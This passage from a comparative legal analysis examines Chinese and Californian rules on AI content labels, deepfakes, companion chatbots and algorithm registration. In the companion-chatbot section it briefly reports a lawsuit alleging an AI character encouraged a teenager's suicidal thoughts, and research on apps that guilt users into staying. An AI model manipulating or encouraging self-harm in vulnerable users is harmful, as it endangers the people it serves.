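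SB 1000 also stops any lawsuit filed before the amendment from continuing if the conduct is no longer illegal, so a company that never offered the visible option in August or September can no longer lose such a case. The hidden label must now also record whether the system created or altered the content, although minor edits such as cropping, resizing or adjusting color do not count. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as voice tools for people who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029. Disability Rights California had warned that labels could make a disabled person's own words look synthetic and reveal the disability. A company that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

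More duties begin on 1 January 2027. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data, which records a file's origin and editing history. They must show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-made and let them inspect the data, and they may not knowingly remove it. Platforms can ignore data that is not compliant or compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a bill tracker's page on another amendment signed on 30 September. From the same date in January, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply models that fail to add the hidden label.

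Camera, phone and recorder models first made for sale in California from 2028 must by default embed a hidden label in what they capture, as far as technically feasible. The committee described the state's plan as labeling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. China's labeling measures cover only synthetic content and place no duty on camera makers.

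There is no federal equivalent. In 2023 Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced the AI Labeling Act, which would have required a visible notice on AI-generated images, audio and video, plus metadata about the tool and the time of creation, but it did not become law. In August 2026 Morgan Lewis still described federal efforts as in their early stages. At the end of September, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a plan that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

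### One image under each law

Suppose a user asks a commercial image generator for a realistic picture of a subway station flood that never happened, then posts it on a large social network.

In China, the operator of an image generator puts a visible notice in the corner of a picture that viewers could mistake for a photograph. It also adds an AIGC field to the file, containing the value 1 for definite AI content, the operator's name and an ID number for the picture. If a user asks for a copy without the notice, the operator can provide one and log the request, but the copy keeps the AIGC field.

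The user must declare the picture as AI-made when posting it. The platform reads the metadata field, puts a notice beside the post and adds its own name and number to the file. If the user posts a screenshot of a clean copy instead, the metadata is lost. The platform must then rely on the user's declaration or its own detection software, and any notice is more tentative.

Regulators could act against the operator if it left out a required label, the platform if it did not carry out its checks, and the user for failing to declare the picture. The user's liability is more serious if the picture spreads as false news.

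In California, the generator's operator must embed the hidden label and provide a verification tool, but it has no duty to put anything visible on the picture. The user who posts the picture has no duty to declare anything under the act, and the platform has none until January 2027. From then, the platform must look for provenance data and, if the picture carries any, display a notice around the picture telling viewers that a generative AI system made it.

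A screenshot changes the result more in California than in China. It leaves a Californian platform no provenance data to read, and the platform has no duty to look for other traces of AI. Someone could still upload the screenshot to the operator's verification tool, which might recognize it if the hidden label includes a watermark that survives the screenshot. If the operator embedded a compliant label, nobody in this example is liable under the act, even though the picture has misled people. If it did not, the operator owes the penalty.

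The operator may also have licensed its generator to another company that switched the labels off. Under SB 1000, once the operator knows this, it has 72 hours to either end the license or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, and to report which it did. If the report does not arrive, or shows that the licensee did neither, the operator must tell the attorney general. SB 1000 does not require operators to monitor their licensees, so an operator that doesn't check on them will have little to report.

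### One text under each law

Now suppose the same user asks a chatbot for a short news report about the flood and posts the text.

Under the Chinese rules, the chatbot's operator can put "AI-generated" at the beginning, middle or end of the text, add a small "AI" marker, or keep a notice on display in the chat window. If the service has a button for copying or exporting the text, the exported file must include a visible label.

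A user can delete a text label in a second, and words pasted into a post carry no file metadata, so the user's declaration and the platform's detection software matter far more for text than for images. The software misses some AI-generated text and flags some human writing. OCPL found many users of the social networks Rednote and Weibo complaining that platforms had flagged posts they wrote themselves, in some cases because they had followed a popular template.

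California's act imposes no duty for AI-generated text at any step. Its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but its requirements for labels and a verification tool cover only images, video and audio. A chatbot company that also generates pictures must label the pictures but not the text.

An earlier version of the bill, in LegiScan's *CA SB942*, would have required the detection tool to handle text as well. The Assembly committee's staff later wrote that it was far less clear how to watermark text than images or video, which may be why the enacted version is narrower. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California lists a separate new protection that requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots.

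The two labeling laws are therefore similar for images, where both require a hidden label, but not for text, where China imposes a full set of duties and California imposes none.

### Could one file satisfy both laws?

Companies that sell in both places need to know whether the hidden labels are compatible. American companies such as OpenAI and Google have voluntarily adopted C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and software can check the signature to see whether someone has changed the file since. SB 1000 does not name C2PA, but it requires hidden labels to comply with, or be able to work with, "widely recognized industry standards". China's measures require compliance with mandatory national standards, which means using the AIGC field.

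The two laws ask for overlapping information:

| Information in the hidden label | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI origin | Definite, possible or suspected | Whether the system created or altered the content |
| Company behind the generator | Name or code | Name |
| System name and version | Not required | Required |
| Time and date | Not required | Required |
| Unique identifier | Required | Required |
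| Distributing platform | Name or code, and its own number | Not required |

A file could meet both California's and China's requirements by carrying both an AIGC field and a C2PA record, which California's act does not prevent. Neither is enough alone, because the AIGC field has no place for the version or date that California requires, and China requires the AIGC field's specific format.

The Chinese standard is less clear, because it allows only one hidden metadata label per file and defines such a label so broadly that a C2PA record stating that AI made the picture could count as a second one. The more natural reading is that the rule prevents a file from collecting several AIGC fields as it passes between platforms. On that reading, one file can satisfy both laws, and a generator's operator could also add China's visible label without breaking California's rules.

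Keeping both records valid as the file moves between platforms is harder. Chinese platforms must write their own details into the file, and if the C2PA signature covers the part they change, the signature will no longer match. A picture that went through a Chinese platform could then reach a Californian one with a C2PA record that fails verification. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the Chinese field outside the signed portion, but neither law requires this.

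Metadata also disappears easily, whichever format it uses. A screenshot removes it, and converting the file or exporting it from editing software can too. California requires its hidden label to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. In practice, this pushes companies towards adding a watermark to the content itself, which China encourages but does not require.

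### Two inventions or one source?

California's labelling duties start in the same month as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content. The shared date does not show where California's duties came from, because the state had already settled on hidden labels, optional visible labels and a free detection tool in 2024. AB 853 then moved the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 to align with the AI Act, according to LexBlog, but left those duties in place.

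Some of the influence on the detailed rules ran from California to Europe. The EU has a code of practice that spells out how companies should mark and detect AI-generated content under Article 50. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker quotes the three chairs of the group that worked on marking and detection. They credit California's act with an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the rules, and describe the European rules as "aligned" with it. Their account seems credible even though a senator's press release is bound to include praise for the senator's law. The chairs were specific about who learned from whom, and Europeans had no obvious reason to understate their own originality.

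The exchange probably went both ways, since negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's text by December 2023, before California passed SB 942. California and the EU have therefore converged without a treaty, but with some coordination between officials.

There is much less evidence that the exchange reached China. China's first label rule, in the 2019 audiovisual rules, predates the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The labeling measures cite only Chinese laws and rules as their basis, and the technical standard relies on only one other document, a Chinese standard for encoding characters. According to an account on the Chinese website zgm.cn, the CAC's reasons for the measures were the spread of false information, damage to the online environment, public calls for legislation, and the need to fill in the label duties in earlier rules.

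All of these reasons are domestic, though an agency can read foreign laws without mentioning them in an announcement. *China's AI Content Labeling Reflects Proactive Global Governance* (Chen and Cen, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, did use foreign evidence about the problem. It supported the new rules with a forecast from Europol, the EU's police agency, that up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026.

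California could have borrowed at most the general design of China's rules, with a hidden label for machines and a visible one for people. Creemers' English version of China's draft deep synthesis rules appeared on the website of a Stanford University project in February 2022, more than two years before SB 942 passed. The CAC's later labeling draft came out two weeks after California's legislature had finished its 2024 session, too late to influence the bill.

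That design is weak evidence of copying. There are few ways to mark a file, and a drafter who wanted to trace one would think of a company name and an identifying number without help. The details that two drafters would be unlikely to invent independently do not match. China has the 5% rule, the Morse code signal and the six-month logs, while California's original act had the million-user threshold, the free tool and a 96-hour deadline for revoking the license of a company that disabled the labels. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong and fake audio before an election in Slovakia, but cites no foreign label law as a model. The failed federal bill of 2023 is a more plausible model, since it already paired a visible notice with metadata.

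Industry has had a clearer effect in California than in China. Becker argued for SB 1000 partly on the grounds that the leading technologies for embedding provenance data had developed and the 2024 text no longer described them accurately, so the legislature changed the law to fit the technology. In China, the CAC proposed the technical standard in its capacity as a Party office, and companies then had six months to implement it.

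On this evidence, China and California seem to have developed their label rules independently. Both governments wanted labels because they faced similar problems, and the labels come in the same two kinds because there are few technical options. China developed the details from its own earlier rules, while California took its technical format from industry and exchanged information with Europe.

### Enforcement in 2026

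China has a much larger enforcement record, partly because its measures took effect eleven months earlier. OCPL covers that record up to June 2026. The CAC runs campaigns called Qinglang ("clean and bright"), which target unregistered AI services, missing labels and tools that remove labels. The police run separate campaigns against online crime, in which they warn, summon or punish people who use AI to spread false news.

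Chinese regulators remove a lot of content, but little compared with what users upload. One CAC campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, some of it for reasons other than missing labels. Rednote alone receives more than nine million posts a day. A researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos there in February, after the CAC's first attempt to make platforms act. OCPL still found many on Rednote and WeChat in early June, after another campaign had begun.

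Labeling rules are hard to enforce partly because detection software is unreliable. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors identified 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly edited. Detectors trained on one model's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a newer model. China's standard specifies a label's height as a percentage but sets no minimum accuracy for the software that platforms use to find unlabeled content. Europe's code discusses error rates but doesn't set a number either. Regulators therefore have to judge whether a platform has done enough, and OCPL concludes that in practice they check whether non-compliance stays within a tolerable range.

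Platforms differ in how willing they are to police AI-generated content. Rednote handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April, including more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts. OCPL thinks Rednote went well beyond what the state required because it depends on users who believe they are talking to other people. A platform that earns its money from traffic has less reason to be strict.

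AI services have also found commercial uses for the rules. Dreamina, a generator owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance, puts a visible watermark on free users' pictures but not on those of paying subscribers. This may be lawful if the service keeps its logs and has an adequate user agreement, since Article 9 lets users request copies without a visible label. But it means that the service charges for an exception to the rules, and that a visible label shows the user hasn't paid.

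California has had only four months to enforce its act, and it changed the rules two months in. Officials can now sue only companies that make generators or license them. The attorney general must also set up a channel for reports about licensees that remove labels. The sceptics' prediction that enforcement will remain different can't be tested fairly until the platform duties have been in force for a while.

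ByteDance may provide an early comparison. Seedance 2.0, its video generator for overseas users, adds no visible watermark by default because the Chinese measures do not apply to it. People in China can still reach it through a virtual private network. SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so any version of the service publicly accessible in California needs a hidden label, however few Californians use it.

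## Deepfakes and companion chatbots

Labeling a video as synthetic informs viewers but does little for the person whose face is in it. Both countries have separate rules for that harm, and since 2025 both have also acted on companion chatbots, AI services that play the part of a friend or partner. If shared problems explain why the two countries' rules look alike, each of these problems should have led to roughly the same law in both places, but the deepfake laws are only partly alike.

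### Consent before the fake is made

China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, apply when someone makes a fake. They bind the companies that offer the tools and the "technical supporters" that supply the underlying technology. The law firm Han Kun, in a 2026 survey of Chinese AI rules, thinks short-video platforms, AI dubbing tools and virtual-idol apps may all be covered. A provider whose tool can edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. Providers must also register users and verify their real identities, so a lawful service will have the name of anyone who uses it to make a fake.

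The consent clause, in the passage that Asia Society quotes, does not require the provider to check that the user asked for consent. A victim who never consented therefore depends largely on the courts and on the Civil Code's protection of likeness and voice.

The Beijing Internet Court has begun to work out what that protection covers. In September 2025 it published eight AI disputes as examples for other courts, translated in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. In one, a voice actor surnamed Yin discovered a synthetic version of Yin's voice on several popular apps. Yin had made a recording for a media company, which owned the copyright in it. The media company passed the audio to a software company, which built a text-to-speech product from it. The court held that owning the copyright in a recording does not include the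 right to clone the speaker's voice. It asked whether ordinary listeners could connect the synthetic voice with Yin by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, and found that they could. The media company and the software company had to pay damages. A platform that had bought the finished product in good faith had to apologize but owed no damages.

A second case shows how the court distinguishes between these rights. A face-swapping app took videos by Liao, a blogger who performs in historical costume, and let paying users put their own faces on Liao's body. The court rejected Liao's likeness claim because viewers of the altered videos would recognize somebody else. But it ordered an apology and compensation because the app had analyzed Liao's facial data without permission to replace the face.

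The Supreme People's Court has adopted the voice case as a model for other courts, and in 2026 it issued guidance on providers' liability. The Beijing judges reached both results by extending rights in likeness, voice and personal data that Chinese law already recognized, as the explanation based on existing law predicts.

### Removal after the fake is published

American federal law applies later, once an image is public. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent. The ban covers both authentic and synthetic images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

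The act also requires platforms to give people a way to request the removal of such images. Platforms had a year to prepare before this duty took effect on 19 May 2026. They must remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the act. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The act doesn't require platforms to remove images without a request, but the FTC advises companies to use hashing, which gives a known image a digital fingerprint so that software can catch it if someone uploads it again, as the National Law Review reports.

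This design gives the FTC only an indirect hold on the companies that make the fakes. In May it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply with*, 2026). In its template letter, the FTC objects that the site offers no way to request removal of intimate images that appear on it, not that its software undresses people. A Chinese provider of the same tool would be in breach if it failed to prompt users to get the subject's consent, even if it hosted no pictures.

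The act also gives victims no right to sue. Since 2022, people whose real intimate pictures were shared without consent have been able to sue in federal court, and the DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but by late November the House still had not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. The bill would apply at an earlier stage than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that there was no consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a victim would have ten years to sue. A label admitting that the image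 is fake would be no defense, which shows that labeling rules and deepfake rules address different harms.

The NO FAKES Act would go beyond sexual images by creating a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness, and liability for AI replicas made without permission (S&P Global, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June, but the full Senate and House have yet to vote. Its sponsors describe the right as intellectual property that passes to a person's family after death, according to Rep. Dean's office. Yin's claim in Beijing was for injury to a personal right, but the bill is meant to cover American voice actors in the same position.

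The bill would require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes and let them avoid liability by doing so when they discover them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Civil-liberties groups dislike this provision. In *Tell Congress* (2026), Trendacosta argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. The objection has some force, because a company that escapes liability by deleting material has little reason to defend a lawful parody. The bill does exclude some replicas that the First Amendment protects, and it would override future state laws on digital replicas (Piracy Monitor), whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves state takedown laws in place.

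Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act*, an online legal guide, counts 47 states that had some kind of deepfake law by January 2026, more than 40 of which had criminalized nonconsensual pornography. The count is rough, but it explains why a victim's ability to sue over a fake still depends heavily on where they live.

### The mayor and the water supply

Suppose someone posts a fake video in which a city's mayor admits that the tap water is unsafe.

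China's deep synthesis rules require a provider that discovers its service has been used to produce or spread false information to act promptly, keep the records and report to the internet authorities. This duty applies even if no victim has complained, though the rules set no deadline comparable to the American 48 hours. The rules also forbid using these services to "harm the image of the nation", so a fake that embarrasses the state can be illegal even if it depicts nobody in particular.

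Chinese officials were concerned about the political effects of deepfakes from the start. When the CAC explained its 2019 rules on online audio and video, it warned that deepfakes could endanger national security and social stability and create political risks. It also mentioned the rights of individuals, but later in the list.

No federal statute in the United States bans the video. The mayor could sue for defamation, but such suits are slow and hard for public officials to win. If the video were a political advertisement, it might need a disclaimer, which 28 states require on AI-generated political material, according to Recording Law. A wider ban would face First Amendment problems. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued the state. The TAKE IT DOWN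 Act avoids most of these problems because it covers only intimate images, where the subject's privacy interest is strong and the public has little claim to see the picture.

The two countries' laws therefore overlap mainly on sexual images and, if NO FAKES passes, on the commercial use of someone's face or voice. Both governments now give the people in face-swap videos some protection. The shared-problem explanation can account for that protection but not for the clauses on rumors and national image, which address a problem that American lawmakers either do not recognize or may not legislate against.

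The texts of the rules give weaker support to the idea that one country copied the other. The American act has no equivalent of China's prompt for consent, identity checks or reports to the authorities, and China's deep synthesis rules have no equivalent of the act's 48-hour limit. Sheehan found that Chinese officials learned about deepfakes partly from American research, but they took from it an account of the danger rather than a model for the rules.

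### Removals and warning letters in 2026

By 2 September 2026, a nationwide Chinese campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalized over 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). It targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people, and material that infringes the rights of minors. The CAC published examples of those it had punished, including accounts that used face and voice swapping to pose as public figures.

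Platforms carried out much of the enforcement. Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others expanded the databases they use to recognize manipulated faces and cloned voices, and phone makers' app stores rechecked apps they had already listed. Beijing's local office pressed platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, while Shanghai's had them audit themselves.

The 5.61 million figure combines all four targets, so it doesn't show how many deepfake victims got a picture taken down. It also doesn't measure how far China is ahead, because images that American platforms remove within 48 hours of a request aren't counted in a government total, and the FTC's 12 letters were a first step in the first month of enforcement. The agencies' choice of targets is more informative. The FTC began with nudify sites, which are close to the harm that prompted the act. The CAC put fabricated news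 and impersonation in the same campaign as sexual content, which fits its responsibility for the online environment as a whole.

The campaign also covered chatbots. The CAC penalized platforms hosting AI agents whose cover images, profiles or conversations contained sexually explicit material or other content harmful to minors. Chatbots can also use a real person's likeness, and another of the Beijing Internet Court's examples, also adopted by the SPC, holds that creating a virtual image of someone without permission infringes that person's rights. In spring 2026 the CAC also took comments on draft rules for "digital virtual humans". Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, see the draft as filling the gap between rules on conversation and rules on robots.

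### Two laws on artificial companions

Companion chatbots are a clearer test than deepfakes because it is easy to date when the two countries' rules became more alike. Before 2025, neither country had rules written specifically for companion chatbots, though China's 2023 measures on generative AI included a vague, unenforced line about addiction. By July 2026, California and China each had a detailed law in force.

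California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, came before China's. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Steve Padilla wrote it with Senator Becker, who also wrote the state's label act. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law targets the "emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", especially their responses to users who talk about self-harm. The CAC and four other departments issued China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and the measures took effect on 15 July. The comparison below uses the enacted text of SB 243, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and a full Japanese translation of the final Chinese measures by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

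| | California SB 243 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Where a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | All users |
| Break reminder | At least every three hours, for known minors | After every two hours of continuous use, for all users |
| Talk of suicide | Published protocol, including referral to a crisis service | Calming replies, practical help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
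| Minors | No sexually explicit images or urging to sexual conduct | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companion services under 14; a "minor mode" |
| Data from conversations | No specific rule | Separate consent before training on sensitive personal data |
| Who enforces | Injured users, through the courts | The CAC and other agencies |

The two-hour reminder applies to all users, though lawyers have read it differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence. Article 18 does limit one duty to those users, a pop-up saying that the conversation is AI-generated, but the time reminder is in a separate sentence without that condition.

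The rules differ greatly in practice. Suppose a 16-year-old and a 35-year-old each spend five hours with an AI boyfriend. In California, the 16-year-old gets a reminder after three hours if the company knows the user's age. The 35-year-old gets no reminder, and must be told that the boyfriend is software only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. In China, the company may not offer the 16-year-old a virtual boyfriend at all, and it must take effective measures to identify minors, so not knowing the user's age is a weak defence. The 35-year-old gets a reminder after two hours and another after four.

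If either of them mentions suicide, the Californian company must follow the protocol published on its website, which must include a referral to a crisis line or similar service. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it made these referrals. The Chinese company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details users may have had to provide when they signed up. The Chinese user therefore has less privacy than the Californian, and neither law has been in force long enough for anyone to know whether contacting someone saves lives.

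The California and Chinese rules also differ on what happens after a failure. An injured Californian can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Chinese measures create no private right to sue. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations, and in serious cases they can close the service. Fines run up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. Thirty injured Californians could recover the same total at $1,000 each. The heavier Chinese penalty is losing the service or its place in app stores. The stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it. Providers must do the assessment at launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

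In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the contrast as one between centralized oversight and the threat of lawsuits. China prescribes more of the safeguards itself, while California leaves companies some freedom to choose their own, but they can be sued if they choose badly.

### How the drafts changed

Revisions to each text changed how closely it resembled the other. Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025 with a clause against rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use. According to Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University who compared the American and Chinese texts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and the clause was removed. A requirement for outside audits was also removed after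 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it. The final act therefore contains little about dependence beyond the reminder.

China's final measures still focus on dependence. They forbid providers to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Companies also may not obstruct a user who asks to leave. Xin connects this clause with Harvard Business School research on companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

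In other respects the Chinese text became less strict between the draft of 27 December 2025 and April. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly spoke of suicide. A US commentary in Tech Policy Press praised the premise that platforms should employ staff for such moments. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, worried that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final measures drop the takeover but keep the call to an emergency contact. The limit on using conversations for training now covers only sensitive personal information, much as Singer and Sheehan had predicted, since almost every company trains on its users' chats. The final measures also drop a ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives.

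China's rules on minors, however, moved further from California's. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship services for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final version bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18.

The most suggestive change in the Chinese measures was to their scope, which moved closer to that of California's SB 243. The draft, as published by Huanqiu, covered any service that simulates human personality and engages in emotional interaction, which might describe almost any chatbot. The final measures require *continuing* emotional interaction and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. SB 243, already in force by then, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and exempts customer service, productivity tools and internal research.

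That could be borrowing, but it could as easily result from complaints by Chinese companies whose general-purpose assistants the draft would have covered. Any drafter asked to exempt ordinary chatbots would probably think of customer service first. There is no way to tell without the consultation responses, and the lists differ in detail. California exempts video-game characters and smart speakers, which the Chinese text does not mention.

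### American deaths in Chinese policy debates

There is better evidence that Chinese drafters reacted to American events. After a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself in 2024, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy circles frequently cite the case, although no incident in China had received comparable publicity. They say this attention led a Chinese standards body to include dependence on human-like AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, and that the draft measures acted on those concerns. A commentary on the draft by the law firm Han Kun also cites media reports that extreme incidents had hastened the demand for regulation.

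The Chinese drafters could also have borrowed wording from American laws, given the order of events. New York's law on AI companions, one of the first, took effect on 5 November 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 243. The Chinese draft came out 75 days after he signed it. Singer and Sheehan think the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts what it finds useful.

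The reminder intervals suggest independent drafting, though. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all users, and California requires one every three hours for known minors. Three hours is an arbitrary figure, so the match between the two states suggests copying. A Chinese drafter working from either text would have seen that figure, but the CAC chose two hours. Periodic reminders were not new in China anyway. The government had long limited minors' time on video games and required mobile providers to offer a minor mode, and Singer and Sheehan describe the CAC's measures as the first use of that anti-addiction toolkit on AI.

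Chatbots thus support the copying explanation more than deepfakes do, though China most clearly copied the alarm about the harm. The Chinese government acted on US lawsuits, which doesn't fit a simple version of the shared-problem view, in which each country regulates a harm after suffering it. But the underlying problem existed in China too. A study cited by SiliconANGLE (2025) found that 45.8% of Chinese university students had used AI chatbots in the previous month, and that those users were significantly more depressed than the other students. This doesn't show that chatbots cause depression, since unhappy students may be more likely to seek them out, but it gave regulators a domestic reason to take a foreign case seriously.

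Borrowing may well become more direct. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticize the final measures for loose definitions and for sorting vulnerable users almost entirely by age. Drawing on foreign experience, they propose that regulators also consider a user's mental condition. A bill before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026 proposed tighter duties to keep chatbots from exchanging sexually explicit material with minors. The CAC's standards committee has called for submissions on a technical standard to accompany the Chinese measures. One of its members, Hong Yanqing, has proposed a definition of emotional interaction that is more specific than anything in American statutes. A conversation would count if it met two of three tests: the system is reading the user's emotions, the reading changes the system's replies, and the replies follow a structured empathetic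 style.

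## Algorithm registration

Since March 2022, China has required some companies to file details of their algorithms with the government. No US statute in force in 2026 imposes a comparable duty on ordinary consumer services. The nearest equivalent is a disclosure statement that New York will require from the largest AI developers starting on 1 January 2027. Registration is the hardest test of whether the two countries' rules are alike, because a filing can be anything from a list of contact details to an application for a license.

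### Filing under the 2022 recommendation rules

The duty to register algorithms comes from Article 24 of China's recommendation rules (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but the rules define neither phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the public in China, including those developed abroad.

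Han Kun's survey of Chinese AI rules lists algorithms that generate, personalize, rank, and search or filter content, and those that schedule work. The rules therefore cover short-video feeds, shopping sites' search pages and the systems that assign orders to food couriers. In 2023, the deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to services that generate images, voices and video, and to the companies that supply the underlying technology.

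Companies file through a CAC website that opened on the day the rules took effect. They first submit a business license, identity documents for their legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. They then describe the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture, logic and safeguards. Finally, they describe the product, stating where in the app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use it each month, whether users can switch off personalization, and how it protects young people.

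The most laborious part of registration is a security self-assessment, for which the CAC provides a different template for each type of algorithm. Companies with recommendation feeds must address bias and manipulation, while those with generative services must address national security and misinformation. Only the template for scheduling algorithms requires companies to evaluate the algorithm's decisions, which were the issue for the couriers whose treatment caused the outcry in 2020.

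Very little of this reaches the public. A published entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and a filing number. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) noted that ordinary users could obtain filing information from the website. But Pi and colleagues found no way to search or filter the register as a whole. The CAC releases approved filings in batches, as Word documents, so anyone who wants the full list has to download and combine them.

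A company that has filed must report any change to the information it submitted within ten working days of the change, and must cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

On paper, registration is closer to notification than to approval. Article 24 requires a company to file within ten working days after it starts a service. Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to accept a complete file and issue a number, and the only ground it mentions for rejection is missing paperwork. The penalties are also modest. In Digital Policy Alert's English text, a company that fails to file gets a warning or an order to do so. If it ignores the order, or the case is serious, officials can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000).

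Enforcement is stricter than the written rules. Some app stores, acting on regulators' instructions, now require a filing number before they list a new app, so companies that depend on those stores must get one before launch. Regulators have also had unfiled services taken down. Pi and colleagues therefore describe the whole system as pre-market approval. That is an overstatement for ordinary recommendation algorithms, where their own comparison finds only a procedural check through the online system, but it fits generative AI much better.

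### The separate filing for generative AI

The Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, were less strict than the CAC had first proposed. Article 17 requires providers whose services can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. Officials developed that short article into a second, more demanding procedure, which Pi and colleagues call large-model filing.

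A provider applies through the cyberspace office of its city or province. It submits everything in an ordinary algorithm filing, plus its service agreement, its rules for the people who label its training data, its list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. Local officials then test the model and consult with the company, often over several rounds. This offline stage makes the procedure resemble a license, but the published rules describe it less than any other stage, and Pi and colleagues point out that it has no explicit legal basis.

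A company whose app simply calls someone else's filed model through a programming interface registers the app with the local office instead of repeating the full filing. Once the app is live, it must display the model's name and filing number, either prominently in the app or on the product's details page.

### Question banks and pass rates

The tests come from a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Unlike the labeling standard, it is recommended rather than mandatory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

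The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, promotes terrorism, or spreads false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of people's rights such as privacy and likeness, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not mention weapons of mass destruction or an AI system escaping human control.

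A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. It must refresh the bank monthly. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it must update weekly. Testers then take samples:

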